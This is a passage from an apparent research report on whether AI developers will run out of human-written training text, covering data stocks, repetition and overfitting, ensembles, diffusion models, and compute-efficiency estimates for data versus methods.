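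These counts are only roughly comparable. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tested. The counts also include text that people didn't write, such as the synthetic data in the A.X K2 total. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text makes up about a quarter of the 21.6 terabytes of listed data. The rest includes worked mathematics, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewritten text. Developers have therefore used less of the human-written stock than their token counts suggest.

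Published figures also leave out some of the most important models. OpenAI and Google gave no dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred them from estimated training compute. At about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, each model would have needed about 13 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 58 trillion tokens for a run of 10^27 FLOP, or 129 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. If any developer has trained such a model, developers are much closer to using the whole stock of text than the table implies.

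Developers of open models disclose more about their training data, but usually only its total size. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven met the criterion for data size, but only two met the criterion for languages and only three met the one for subject areas. Later releases were often less informative, as with DeepSeek, whose score fell from 6 to 3 over successive models. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of a 33-trillion-token training set is new human writing and how much is repeated or machine-generated text.

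### Closed websites and private text

Some of the text in the estimate is becoming harder to use. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the websites behind C4, the collection of web text described earlier. It found that over about a year, website owners had closed off roughly 5 per cent of C4's tokens to AI crawlers, the programs that copy pages for training. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was about 28 per cent.

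If demand doubles every year, losing 5 per cent of the stock of text would mean developers run out only about a month sooner. Losing well-maintained sources could do more damage to quality and coverage, especially for recent events, since developers may still have copies of older pages.

Court rulings could remove text more abruptly, or make it more expensive. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use for Anthropic, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Even if a ruling put half the stock off limits, text would run out only a year sooner at the same rate of growth, though a developer that had to discard and retrain a model would be affected immediately.

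Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many tokens Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit each hold and divided each figure by the site's share of web traffic. This gave four estimates of the text on all such platforms, ranging from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. The range is so wide that the mean is only a rough guide.

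The estimate for private messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 and reaches a total of more than 1,000 trillion tokens. It seems to convert words to tokens incorrectly, counting an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, when at 0.8 words per token it would be about 7. Correcting this would raise the total by more than half.

Adding all this private text to the indexed web could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers also seem unlikely to use most of it. Training on private messages would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits, social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and rival companies control different platforms.

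Paying people to write more would not help much, because it is a very expensive way to add text in bulk. The researchers calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paid writing can still fill gaps in coverage, such as a shortage of expert explanations.

### Larger models on the same text

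Once developers are using the whole stock of human-written text, they can still train a larger model on the same text, which gives it fewer tokens per parameter than the last one. Training a model on fewer tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio is called undertraining, the opposite of overtraining.

Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how far adding parameters could reduce the loss if the data were fixed at 300 trillion tokens. As the number of parameters grows, the model-size term, A/N^α, shrinks towards zero, but the data term, B/D^β, stays the same, so the loss levels off.

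At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The table starts from that training run and, like the paper, uses the constants re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column shows how much compute would reach the same loss if text were unlimited and developers could keep the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

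| Compute spent on the fixed text | Loss above the irreducible minimum | Compute needed for the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.0232 | 1 times |
| 10 times | 0.0162 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 0.0131 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.0117 | 46 times |
| No limit | 0.0106 | 83 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute does as much good as a sevenfold increase would with unlimited text. The next is equivalent to only about a 3.3-fold increase, and the one after that to less than a twofold increase. Even an infinitely large model would perform no better than one trained with 83 times the original compute and unlimited text, which is the plateau of about two orders of magnitude that the researchers report. They expect undertraining to sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years.

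The calculation applies the formula to 300 trillion tokens, 600 times the maximum of 500 billion used in the experiments behind it. It also treats repeated text as if it were new. The losses in the table are tiny, and they differ by only about 0.013 from the first row to the last, which is close to the size of the prediction errors in recent scaling laws. Cost could also end the process sooner, since a model with 150 trillion parameters would be extremely expensive to run. The general pattern of diminishing returns is more trustworthy than the figure of 83.

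### A slowdown or a stop

In this model, a shortage of text causes a gradual slowdown, with no abrupt change in the year when training sets catch up with the stock. Each further increase in compute produces a smaller gain than the one before. Good text on one subject or in one language could run out much earlier than the total, so the slowdown would probably affect some skills before others.

The few statements from the laboratories fit this picture. *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited and presents an optimiser that gets more out of each token. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would cause progress from scaling to stagnate. *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a Data Stewards commentary on Stanford University's annual AI Index, says leading researchers are increasingly worried about "peak data", which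 it says could come between 2026 and 2032. Those are the same years as in Epoch AI's interval, so they probably come from the same forecast and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 16 points a year up to September 2026, while the largest published training sets hardly grew. This doesn't prove that text is plentiful, because the developers of the leading models on the index don't publish their dataset sizes, and gains from reinforcement learning could be hiding a slowdown in pretraining.

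A long shortage of text could also lead to a sudden gain later. Suppose developers have used all the text, and their compute keeps growing fourfold each year. After a little over three years, they would have 100 times the compute, but would benefit only as much as they would have from 25 times the compute with enough text. If a new source then supplied ten times as much text of equal quality, their next models could recover the missing factor of four, which is a year's growth in compute. After five years of shortage, the missing factor would be about 22, or just over two years' growth. People following the models would see an abrupt improvement, although by the AI Impacts method much of it would count as catching up with the old trend.

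## Repeating text and learning more from it

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens assumes that developers will train on the same text several times. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much models can gain from repeated training on a fixed collection of text, and more recently they have found ways for models to learn more from each token. Some of these methods look powerful, but researchers have tested them only on small amounts of text.

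### What another pass is worth

An epoch is one full pass through a training dataset. By the second epoch, a model has already learned some of what the text can teach it, so the pass is worth less than the same amount of new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula for this in 2023. As Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, it assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives approximately:

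D' = U + U·R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. R* sets how fast repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate it at about 15 for ordinary language models, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the last. Four epochs (three repeats) are then as useful as a single pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text. Forty epochs are worth about 15 times the distinct text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. Epoch AI's upper limit, a factor of five, corresponds to fewer than six epochs.

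D' replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, so the gains from repetition shrink along the same curve as the gains from new text. Training for four epochs removes about a third of the loss caused by limited text. Even endless repetition would remove only half to two-thirds, depending on whether one uses the published or re-fitted constants.

### When more passes make a model worse

According to this formula, more repetition can stop helping but never does harm. In practice, models overfit, memorising details of the training text and getting worse at predicting text they haven't seen. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, its loss on unseen text fell at first and then rose. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting their formula.

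Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the formula. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The gap between the predicted and actual loss was the damage from repetition. Each extra epoch did more damage than the last, and the damage was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their formula is:

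L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with parameters per distinct token. P measures how easily a model overfits. Past a certain number of epochs, the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks, and a developer with more compute should use it to train a larger model rather than for more epochs.

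Lovelace and colleagues tested a fuller version, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. At each of two compute budgets, they used 500 million distinct tokens to train the model that each formula predicted would be best. The table gives each model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better.

| Formula used to choose the model | Choice at 1 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity | Choice at 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity |
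|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

A developer who followed either of the older formulas would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model.

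This contradicts the 2023 advice to spend extra compute on more epochs rather than on larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs. Those constants described the Muennighoff team's single-epoch runs poorly. With constants fitted to the team's own runs, its data also favour larger models and fewer epochs.

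### Repeating only part of the data

In large training sets, some text usually appears many times and much more appears only once. Developers deliberately repeat scarce material such as mathematics, and their filters miss some copied web pages.

Repeating even a small part of the training data can do substantial harm. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reserved a fixed 10 per cent of the training tokens for repeats and varied the size of the repeated pool, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times. Medium-sized pools did the most damage. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw a pool of about 4.5 million tokens roughly 155 times, performing no better than a model trained without repeats on 67 per cent of the compute. A likely explanation is that a tiny pool takes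 little capacity to memorise and a large pool is repeated too few times to be memorised, while a medium-sized pool uses up capacity that the model needs for general patterns.

Loss rose by only 1 to 4.2 per cent in the worst cases. That small rise is equivalent to a lot of compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. The conversion from loss to compute depends on a curve fitted to just six models. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. If that trend continued, the number would be about six for a model of 10 billion parameters, which is not an unusual amount of repetition. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, though, because it would put the number below one by about 60 billion parameters.

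Repetition looks much safer when the repeated text is scarce and useful. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, many of them on a small amount of German mixed with plentiful English. For predicting German, the best number of passes through the German text was as high as 15 to 20. The steady supply of new English text seems to have kept the models from overfitting. Chudnovsky and colleagues probably got a different result because each repeated web page in their experiment took the place of a new page of the same kind, while the German experiment had no new German to use instead.

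The best number of passes through specialised text may not fall as models get larger, as long as the rest of their training text grows with them. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100, and filled the rest of the training set with new web text. The best number of passes then rose slightly with model size. It was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. When they instead gave every model the same amount of text, larger models overfitted sooner.

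For now, developers can probably keep repeating their best material a few times when training larger models. Once new web text runs short, the number of tokens per parameter will have to fall as models grow, and the overfitting that Lovelace and colleagues measured will become a bigger problem.

### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become on a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of filtered web text. They began with ordinary training and chose the best model size, number of epochs and learning rate. Making the model larger soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

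Next they strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter can stay large only if training keeps pushing it away from zero, which favours patterns that recur across many pages over details of a single page. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for their largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew. The fitted curve levels off at 3.43, the projected loss of a single, infinitely large model.

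They then trained several models separately, each with different starting parameters and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Each model happens to pick up different features of the text, so an ensemble can do better than any one of its models. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the projected floor was 3.34. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered it to 3.27, although the same settings would have made a single model overfit. Three models together beat the projected floor for a single model of any size.

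The projected loss falls to 3.17 if both the number of models in an ensemble and the size of each model grow without limit. By that projection, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. A single model of that size with strong weight decay matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much.

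Running eight models to produce every token would take a lot of compute, but distillation avoids most of it. The researchers had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained directly. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size.

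The gains also appeared on three sets of science and common-sense questions, where the best ensemble did 9 per cent better on average than the best model trained without the stronger weight decay. The researchers also continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 on average, while one model trained with the standard settings on the full 73 billion scored 39.2. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from using smaller batches and repeating text, which raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens to 35.8, from 30.6 with the standard settings.

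Lovelace and colleagues confirmed that weight decay matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant P by about 70 per cent. But when models saw the text only once, the stronger setting raised the loss at every compute budget tested. Developers with plenty of text therefore had little reason to use the stronger setting.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for ordinary training, strong weight decay and the combined method had similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, and similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the true exponents and floors are equal, the combined method matches ordinary training with about five times as much text at any scale.

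Applying that result to a commercial model is a large extrapolation, since Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are more than 9,000 times the largest amount tested. It assumes that curves fitted to four points hold over that whole range and that developers can afford very oversized models. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens. The same excess for 15 trillion tokens would mean a model with 105 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs would take nearly 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about one and a half times as much as the largest run in Epoch AI's projection for 2028, and an ensemble would need several such models.

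Even if the factor of five held at 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla constants imply that five times as much text would lower the loss by only about 0.015 to 0.03, compared with the reduction of 0.58 at 200 million tokens. The gain would add to that from ordinary repetition, which the baseline already included. It would delay a shortage of text by a little under two years if training sets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The methods look more promising for specialised subjects with small collections of text, where conditions are closer to those in the experiments.

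### Models that fill in blanks

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead learn by filling in blanks. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

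Repeated text is more useful to a diffusion model because the model has to fill in different blanks on each pass, while a left-to-right model gets the same prediction problems from a sentence every time. In a sentence of ten tokens, there are 1,023 ways to hide at least one. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by adding variation to the training of left-to-right models, and concluded that the diffusion models' advantage comes from seeing tokens in many different orders.

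They trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million, the left-to-right models did best at 50 epochs and the diffusion models at 500, the most epochs in that comparison. Fitting the 2023 formula to the diffusion models gave an R* of about 500 instead of 15. The table shows what each value implies.

| Epochs | Worth for a left-to-right model | Worth for a diffusion model |
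|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the distinct text | 4.0 times |
| 40 | 15 times | 39 times |
| 100 | 16 times | 91 times |
| 500 | 16 times | 317 times |
| No limit | 16 times | 501 times |

These figures compare each kind of model only with itself. Earlier studies found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match left-to-right models when both see all their text once. Diffusion models overtake left-to-right models only after a lot of repetition.

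Much of this advantage seems to have come from poor settings for the left-to-right models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison using models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million distinct tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the left-to-right model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the left-to-right model 3.42. The results were also close at two other model sizes. These small differences mean little, because a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper limit on its true loss. Xu and colleagues also reused the left-to-right model's weight decay for the diffusion model and didn't adjust its other settings, so better tuning might still give the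 diffusion model an advantage.

Random blanks helped a little even with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on the original text and, at the same time, on copies with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every size they tested, from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, though it requires extra computation. The gain is useful but far smaller than one might expect from an R* of 500.

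### How much text a person needs

People seem to learn from far less text than any of these models. On the rough assumption that someone hears or reads 30,000 words a day, they will have met about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 270 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on about 55,000 times as much. Even if the daily figure were doubled, Llama 3's training data would still be about 27,000 times larger.

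Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens are therefore close to the amount of language a person takes in. Even at the projected minimum loss of 3.17, a model would typically give the right next token a probability of only about 4 per cent. Models trained on so little text are far less capable than an adult, although people aren't trained to predict tokens and the loss doesn't measure what people know.

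The human brain shows that a learner can have very high sample efficiency, meaning that it needs little data to reach a given level of skill. But comparing the total amount of text a model trains on with the amount of language a person learns from exaggerates the gap between them, so it doesn't show that a huge gain in sample efficiency must be possible. Much of a model's training text covers dozens of languages, many programming languages and the details of medicine and law, and no single person learns all of that. A fair comparison would count only the text needed for the skills that both have, but nobody knows how to separate that text out.

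People also don't start from random parameters. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, which could count as a very long period of earlier training. However, the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must have passed on something more compact, such as a wiring plan, rules for learning and a tendency to notice certain things. It also can't have prepared people specifically for reading or algebra, because writing is only about 5,000 years old. These limits strengthen the case for a large gain, since engineers might be able to copy a compact design. But a short design can still be very hard to find, and evolution had an enormous number of lifetimes to search.

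The other senses also supply a lot of data. If the eyes pass on a megabyte a second, a person takes in about 420 trillion bytes during their waking hours over 20 years, seven times as much as the text used to train Llama 3. Most of this data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently and reason well, so sight can't explain most of the gap. But unlike a model trained only on text, they have hearing and touch, and they can connect words with objects and with the results of their own actions.

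People can also choose what to learn next. A child who doesn't understand a word can ask about it, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. Choosing well can save a lot of data. Someone trying to identify one number out of a million needs only 20 yes-or-no questions if each one halves the remaining possibilities. If they are told one wrong number at a time, they need to hear 999,999 of them. Few subjects divide so neatly, but a learner that can find the gaps in its knowledge should still need fewer examples.

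Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. If breadth, the other senses and active learning each accounted for a factor of ten, the 55,000-fold gap would shrink to about 55-fold, still ten times the factor that Kim and colleagues project for their best method. A large improvement in sample efficiency therefore looks possible, but the human example is little evidence of whether a network trained only on text could achieve it, or of how long researchers would take to work out how.

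## Whether past gains came from better data or better methods

Past breakthroughs offer some evidence about whether the next large gain is more likely to come from new data or a new method. Experiments that separate the effects of the two give mixed results, which depend partly on model size and the year the comparison starts. Some writers take a stronger view and argue that data has nearly always been what was missing.

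### The case that breakthroughs wait for datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made the case for data in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016. For each of six famous advances, he worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
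| Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's near-human labelling of images | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's human-level play on 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data had held the algorithms back, and that building good datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than work on algorithms alone.

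The comparison is biased towards that conclusion. It dates each algorithm from an early ancestor but each dataset from a recent version. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, although its family of networks was 25 years old. Developers also replace their datasets every few years, so a record-breaking system will usually have a recent one whether or not data was the obstacle. They replace their computers regularly too, and Deep Blue's custom chips were newer than its collection of chess games. A list of six successes also leaves out all the datasets that didn't lead to a breakthrough.

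Wissner-Gross's prediction is a better test because he made it before the outcome was known. He thought that, with the right training text, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standard exams within a few years. Machines did learn to do both from huge amounts of text, but they used an architecture published a year after his essay and far more computing power than anyone had used for a language model by 2016.

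Jack Morris, an AI researcher, updated the argument in a 2025 Freethink article, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He ties each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. AlexNet and its successors learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and Transformers learned from the text of the web. Chatbots learned from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models learned from programs that check answers. He says the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s.

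The last pairing stretches the meaning of "data". A program that checks answers contains no examples to learn from, so the model has to produce its own by attempting problems. If anything a model can learn from counts as data, every training method has a data source and the claim can hardly be wrong.

### Whether the Transformer made web text usable

The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. Leading earlier language models included LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can directly use every earlier token in a passage. During training it also processes all the tokens at once, which suits modern chips.

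Plenty of text was already available by 2005. By Wissner-Gross's account, Google's translation system that year drew on more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages, compared with the 1.4 trillion DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Google built a good translator but nothing close to a general-purpose model, because it lacked both the computing power and a method that could turn so much text into broader ability.

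Morris argues that without the Transformer, researchers would have found another architecture. He points to a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. This is good evidence that other designs can work, but it doesn't show that the networks of 2016 would have been enough.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that more directly by training LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. With the data held constant, the method made a large difference, which grew as the models improved.

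### Measuring a gain in computing power

Researchers compare gains from better data and better methods by converting both into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sets out the calculation. Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute that training without the improvement would need to reach the improved model's score. The compute-efficiency gain is C′/C. For example, if the improved model used 10^22 FLOP and matching it without the improvement would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is three.

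Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that choosing an easier or harder performance target could change estimates of how much compute better methods save by about tenfold. The savings look small for an easy target because early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute.

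### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is an efficiency gain of nearly three times a year, with an interval of about 1.5 to 64 times.

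Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and token becomes more valuable every year. The fitted trend gives a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, although they saw no gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

The true rate could be much lower. Developers with the most data also tend to have the best methods, so it is hard to tell from released models which of the two caused the gains. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill points out that the 2024 fit gives data an exponent of only about 0.04. Controlled experiments give much higher values, such as 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data. If extra data helps that much more than the fit implies, better methods account for less of the improvement. Whitfill roughly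 estimates that the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine, which, taken at face value, would mean a halving every six years instead of every eight months.

Other estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a gain of about six times a year. That result depends on how much scores rise with compute alone, which they estimated from three families of Llama models with only four models in each. The yearly gain was 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on which family they used.

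A review in Epoch AI's newsletter found central estimates from 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges from 1.1 to about 300. Small samples can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, times a year. The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 study, guesses the true figure is around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Most of the estimates cover pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

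None of these figures separates the effect of better data from the effect of better methods. A model trained on better text reaches the same score with less compute, and the calculations include that saving in algorithmic progress.

### What filtering does

Much of the improvement in data has come from filtering, or choosing which web pages to train a model on. Software first extracts the readable text from each page, then removes duplicates and applies simple rules, such as discarding pages made up mostly of repeated lines. In many recent pipelines, a small model called a classifier then scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

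OpenWebText, a 2019 public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained about 9 billion tokens. It used Reddit votes to choose pages, as did the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, uses a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model, so it can draw on the whole web, including good pages that nobody mentioned on Reddit.

If one page in ten helps with the skills a developer wants, a perfect filter would give the model ten times as many useful examples for the same compute, but would leave only a tenth of the text. The indexed web holds an estimated 510 trillion tokens, so 51 trillion would remain. That is more than any published training run has used, but a run of 200 trillion tokens would have to go through the text about four times.

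DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of training datasets, claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own classifier-filtered collection. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the older web collections in the comparison were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Good filtering therefore seems to be equivalent to using three to ten times as much compute, at least on the tests that the filter's designers had in mind.

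### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment designed to separate the effects of data and methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (a model's architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one for OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. Because losses on different texts aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

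With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, using the newer text had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and using the newer recipe had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Over six years, these gains average 1.51 times a year from data and 1.24 times from recipes. Multiplying the two gives 1.88 times a year, but the researchers report a combined gain of only 1.57 times a year, based on a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text.

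Over six years the difference is large, because 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times, while the separate gains multiply to 44 times. If all three figures start from the same 2019 baseline, a developer that already had the 2025 text would have gained a further factor of only about 1.25 from the 2025 recipe. A developer that adopted the recipe first would have gained a factor of 3.7 from it and then a factor of about four from the text. The share of the gain credited to data therefore depends on which change comes first. The researchers concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, but the gains seem to overlap a good deal when measured in compute.

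Training also used very little compute, about one sixty-thousandth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The researchers suspect that filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. A very large model may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset, especially if strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times.

The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks mostly reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. The order might well have been different on a programming test.

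The experiment could hardly detect some improvements in recipes, because many of them stop very large training runs from failing or make the finished model cheaper to run, and a small test measures neither. It also left out machine-written text and included only limited tuning of each recipe. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that better selection of web text has contributed a lot since 2019. It gives less reason to expect the same again, because most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, and choosing more carefully from the same pages can bring only limited gains.

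### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

That comparison excludes two of the biggest improvements in method. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs had happened before the first recipe. The researchers also looked for the best model size for each recipe and budget, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues find that these two changes account for most of the efficiency gained from better methods between 2012 and 2023.

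They first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and found that each contributed a gain of less than a factor of two. A newer activation function, the step that transforms signals inside the network, contributed a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order contributed 1.44. The gains overlapped here as well. Four changes made since 2017 would have given a combined gain of 3.55 times if their separate effects multiplied, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33 times.

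They then trained models of different sizes to see how each design improved with compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and found that the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute needed for the same loss grows by a factor of about 2.4. Over six tenfold increases, that ratio grows about two-hundredfold. The older version of the Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes made since 2017 barely affected the exponent.

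At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain over an LSTM comes to about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 times |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| The other changes counted | 2.6 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88 per cent of the total. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and put their share at 91 per cent, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech.

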